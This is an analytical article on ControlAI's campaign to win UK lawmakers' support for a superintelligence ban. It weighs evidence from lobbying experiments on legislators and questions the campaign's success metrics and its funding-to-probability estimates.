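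Support is also hard to define. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high commitment and the People's Pledge as a moderate one. Yet ControlAI asked Labour MPs to endorse their own party's manifesto, while in October 2011 81 Conservatives defied their party's instructions to vote for a referendum. MPs backed the Big Ask by signing a motion, which commits them to very little. Several of the remaining campaigns counted something else. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors, and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts lawmakers who belong to parliamentary groups it supports.

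lgonza and the co-author chose the eight for variety, and say that all are well known and relatively successful. That sets a fairly high standard for ControlAI. But they followed no rule that would have stopped them from leaving out faster campaigns, and none of the eight asked MPs to sign a mild statement on an unfamiliar subject, which would be the most useful comparison.

The number of names a campaign gathers is also a poor guide to whether a law will follow. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began. Zero Hour gathered twice as many names as ControlAI, but in January 2025 MPs adjourned the debate on its bill, which effectively ended the bill's chances. lgonza and the co-author accept that ControlAI's support in Parliament may not turn into policy. They compared only the speed of signing, so their advice to donors depends on much that they did not compare.

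### Would they have signed anyway?

Lawmakers who already worry about AI are more likely to accept a meeting about it. ControlAI's conversion rate therefore includes people who would have agreed with almost anyone who raised the subject.

Hall and Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly choose legislators who share their aims, then give them information, political intelligence and labour. On this account, a briefing might change what Parliament does without changing anyone's mind. For example, a peer already anxious about AI might never have found time to prepare a debate on it without help.

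ControlAI could measure the effect of its invitations in the next country it enters. It would write to a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers first and wait a year or so before writing to the rest. It would then compare the two halves, including the lawmakers who ignored the emails. In Britain, roughly one lawmaker in ten took a meeting and about half of those signed, while perhaps 45 of the other 1,500 or so signed without one. At those rates, a trial would need about 700 lawmakers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the French parliament has 925. The delay would do little to slow the campaign, since a small team can't meet everyone at once.

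Growing news coverage of AI is another possible cause. If it were the main one, lawmakers who were never briefed should have become more vocal at the same pace as those who were. If ControlAI released the meeting dates, a researcher could check this in Hansard by comparing each briefed lawmaker with a similar colleague before and after the meeting. Signatures came in more slowly in 2026 as AI became a bigger story, which suggests that news wasn't their main cause. News better explains what politicians said that September, when dozens of members of Congress reacted to one researcher's resignation within three days.

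The simplest explanation for why MPs sign ControlAI's statement is that they risk very little at the next election by doing so. Hanretty, Mellon and English, in *Members of Parliament are minimally accountable for their issue stances*, studied what happened to MPs whose voters disagreed with them about Brexit. Political Science Now reports that these voters became only about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote for their MP, or 4 points where a challenger agreed with them. Voters care far less about superintelligence than they did about Brexit.

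ControlAI could test how much the briefing adds by emailing the statement alone to some randomly chosen lawmakers and offering others a meeting as well. If the two groups signed at similar rates, the meetings would add little. More than 70 MPs and peers have since asked for a ban, a more demanding act that is harder to explain as politeness than signing the statement. But most MPs have done nothing, and if voters hardly punish MPs for their positions, fear of voters doesn't explain why. Party discipline and a lack of interest are more likely reasons.

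### Experiments on real legislators

A few researchers have avoided these problems by randomly choosing which legislators received a message. None tested a briefing about extinction, but some tested methods similar to parts of ControlAI's work.

Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, tested whether messages from constituents affect legislators' votes. *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023) reports that emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. In Michigan in 2011, he and Rick Cole worked with a coalition that wanted schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm rang constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator and none to the rest. *Constituent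 contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls raised support on the final vote by 11 to 12 points, with no detectable difference when legislators received more calls.

These effects are large for so little effort, but the settings were unusual. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research, notes that the New Hampshire legislators each represented only about 3,000 people and received three emails on average. Bergan warns that anti-bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and expects smaller effects on publicised and polarised issues. Superintelligence was arguably a similarly low-profile issue in Britain in 2025, but it no longer is in Washington.

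Both experiments also involved requests for a vote on a particular bill, whereas ControlAI's standard letter expresses a general concern. In the review's rough model, which scales the results up to Congress, changing the outcome of one vote takes about two million messages. By that estimate, ControlAI's 200,000 messages would have had about a one in ten chance of changing one outcome if they had all gone to Congress about the same bill.

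There is little British evidence on this. In 2019 the main anti-Brexit campaign ran a randomised test of its mass emails on 119,362 supporters. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that the emails affected whether supporters lobbied their MPs. The experiment studied the supporters, so it does not show how MPs responded.

The experiment most like a briefing comes from Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators for about 15 minutes each. He gave each of them a page of research on each of four bills, picked at random from 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer (2018) found in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* that the briefings raised cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds their name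 to a bill, by 60 per cent. One bill had a flaw, and legislators who heard about it became less likely to support that bill, so they were evidently responding to the information and not just being polite.

Few legislators cosponsor any given bill, so a rise of 60 per cent adds only a small number of supporters. Zelizer told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he had to talk to about 20 legislators to gain one extra cosponsor. If ControlAI's briefings had the same effect, 160 of them would have produced about eight supporters who wouldn't have signed otherwise. The campaign credits them with up to 80. The true figure is probably well above eight, because ControlAI asks directly for support and Zelizer only supplied information. But ControlAI's count, unlike Zelizer's, doesn't exclude legislators who would have signed anyway.

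Zelizer also found that his briefings spread. The legislators shared offices in pairs, and the effect on an office-mate was about 60 per cent as large as the effect on the legislator who was briefed. If some of the British lawmakers who signed without a briefing had heard about superintelligence from a colleague who'd had one, the conversion rate understates the briefings' effect.

His meetings had the most effect on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, which fits Hall and Deardorff's account. He also worked for a caucus inside the legislature on a popular cause, whereas ControlAI is an outside group making a disputed claim.

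### When the messenger is a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether outsiders have the same effect. In the first of its four experiments, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans met legislators in the same Southern state. He already knew many of them and saw 22 of the 24 on his list. A caucus staffer gave the same information to a different group. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills that nobody had briefed them on, 13.5 per cent of those the campaigner had briefed them on and 26.7 per cent of those the staffer had briefed them on.

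Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators, but that they are wary of information from lobbyists. The evidence for the staffer's advantage is weaker than it looks from those percentages. By chance, his briefings more often covered two bills that were popular anyway. Once the researchers adjusted for this, his effect shrank to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be zero. The campaigner's effect was slightly negative, with a standard error of 2.1. He might have raised support by an undetected 2 or 3 points, but an effect as large as the 5 points Zelizer found in 2015 is unlikely.

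The other three experiments are less informative about briefings. Professional lobbyists in a Northern state sent legislators research on funding for higher education, mostly by email, and asked them to tweet their support. Very few did, and in the last experiment none did, whether or not they had received the email.

Camp and colleagues mention two further experiments. In one, calls from an interest group's employee made no difference, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists who talked to a legislator's staffer over dinner won more support, while those who talked to one in the capitol building didn't. A dinner may help because it is longer or friendlier, or because it creates a sense of obligation, and these explanations would have quite different implications for ControlAI.

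All four lobbying experiments took place after the bills had been written. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding what to discuss or drafting a text. They also suggest that lobbying may be a poor way to persuade many legislators to join a coalition. ControlAI does both kinds of work, and on this evidence its help with drafting and debates may matter more than its list of names. But the lawmakers it briefs had usually heard nothing about the subject before, while a legislator who gets a page about college grants has already heard most of it. A first conversation on a new subject could therefore have a larger effect than any of these experiments measured.

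*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the one large experiment on AI itself. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators on behalf of a non-partisan think tank. Some emails contained a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others contained expert information, and a third group only described the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the plain description, and expert information raised it by about as much. Economic and ethical themes worked equally well in both parties.

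The result is useful for writing cold emails, but "engagement" meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. A legislator can do all of these and still oppose every AI law. None of the emails mentioned extinction.

Legislators also judge the messenger by whether they agree with the message. In a survey experiment that Bergan describes, local officials read an imaginary email about the minimum wage and thought less of the writer when they disagreed with it. They were more willing to accept that the writer understood the issue when the email cited a study. García Martínez's list of scientists may help her in the same way with sceptical lawmakers, though they could take her seriously without changing their minds.

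### Speeches and bills

ControlAI's stricter measure is the number of public declarations that briefed lawmakers have made about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. That number had reached 21 in the UK by spring 2026.

Miotti and colleagues count declarations, not people, so one peer who speaks often could supply several. A good share may come from the two Lords debates in January. Read literally, the rule would also count a speech by a briefed peer who argued against preventing superintelligence. ControlAI presumably excludes such speeches, but Miotti and colleagues don't list the 21 declarations.

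They say that with measures like this there is "no danger" of staff fooling themselves about their progress. But staff who want the number to rise have a reason to brief lawmakers who were about to speak anyway. An independent researcher could count the speeches each lawmaker gave in the year before being briefed, which would at least show who was already interested.

The parliamentary record offers better evidence of cause and effect in a few individual cases. Miotti says the UK coalition "led to" the two Lords debates, and both peers who opened them thanked ControlAI. The clearest case is Alex Sobel's bill, because ControlAI wrote it. Sobel might have found another way to raise the subject, but he wouldn't have had this text to introduce without ControlAI. This evidence covers perhaps a handful of lawmakers. It shows that ControlAI can help willing lawmakers do more, but not how many unwilling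 ones it has won over.

### Whom ministers meet

AI companies had far more meetings with ministers than ControlAI, which was meeting backbenchers. Using official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry had 314 meetings, or about five a week, and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry participants combined. At least 12 AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms.

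Part of this gap exists because ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament. The figures also exclude companies' meetings with MPs, which nobody has to disclose, as well as informal contacts and meetings with ministers' advisers. Ministers responsible for technology would also be negligent if they never met technology companies.

Meetings don't necessarily give companies influence, just as they don't for campaigners. If Camp and colleagues are right that lobbyists rarely change legislators' positions, some of those 530 meetings may have achieved very little. But ministers control the parliamentary timetable, and they have refused to support Sobel's bill. Andy Burnham named AI companies among those who had informed his principles for AI, but gave no sign that the MPs and peers who wanted a ban had changed his mind.

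### A one in ten chance for $50 million

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. They call the $50 million figure very rough and say it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

The percentages come mostly from gut feeling, but the authors list six obstacles they considered. ControlAI must keep a healthy culture while it grows very fast. Its cautious estimates, such as how many people see an advert for each dollar, must hold. The method must work on a larger scale, and donors must keep paying if it takes more than a year. Superintelligence must become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must act on a correct understanding of the danger. The United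 States, China and other major powers must join a ban, or the countries that do join must be strong enough to deter the rest.

One reader objected that the article gave no reason to believe 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.3, and asked for any record of accurate forecasts, such as past annual reports whose predictions had come true. Another replied that people in this community routinely use gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are, and that a campaigner's skill at forecasting may have little to do with their skill at running a non-profit.

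ControlAI replied that two of the authors had guessed separately and had both arrived at figures close to 10 and 30 per cent. One had started by giving each obstacle a probability, but stopped because a forecaster can make the total as low as he likes by thinking of more obstacles. He used his intuitive estimate instead, which was by then slightly lower than before he started. ControlAI also removed the probability from the article's title.

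Two colleagues who work on the same plan and read the same material aren't really independent, so their agreement adds little. Multiplying the chances of passing each obstacle shows how much the estimate assumes, although the worry about this kind of calculation is reasonable. For a total of 10 per cent, ControlAI would need about a 68 per cent chance of passing each of the six obstacles, given that it had passed the ones before. If each chance were 50 per cent, the total would be under 2 per cent. The British campaign is some evidence that the method can grow, but it isn't evidence of whether China would join a ban.

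Miotti and colleagues think they need less money than other campaigns because almost nobody wants to die, so no large interest group should fight for the other side. They say $50 million is at most a tenth of what other campaigns on major issues cost, but the three American examples they give cost between about $185 million and $400 million, which is four to eight times $50 million. Opponents can also deny that extinction is likely without being in favour of it. When a reader asked about this, ControlAI replied that it expected the industry to spread doubt whether or not ControlAI had more money.

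The estimate also leaves out the chance of a ban without ControlAI. Governments might agree on one after a disaster, or because the heads of AI companies asked for it. If the chance of a ban were 4 per cent without the money and 10 per cent with it, donors would be paying for the extra 6 percentage points. They might also have to pay for several years, since the $50 million is an annual budget and the authors speak of success in "the next few years".

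Some of ControlAI's shorter-term forecasts would be much easier to check. For instance, it expects that $50 million would increase its mailing list from 180,000 subscribers to 2 million within a year. If donors funded that year, they would find out how good its forecasts were long before anyone negotiated a treaty.
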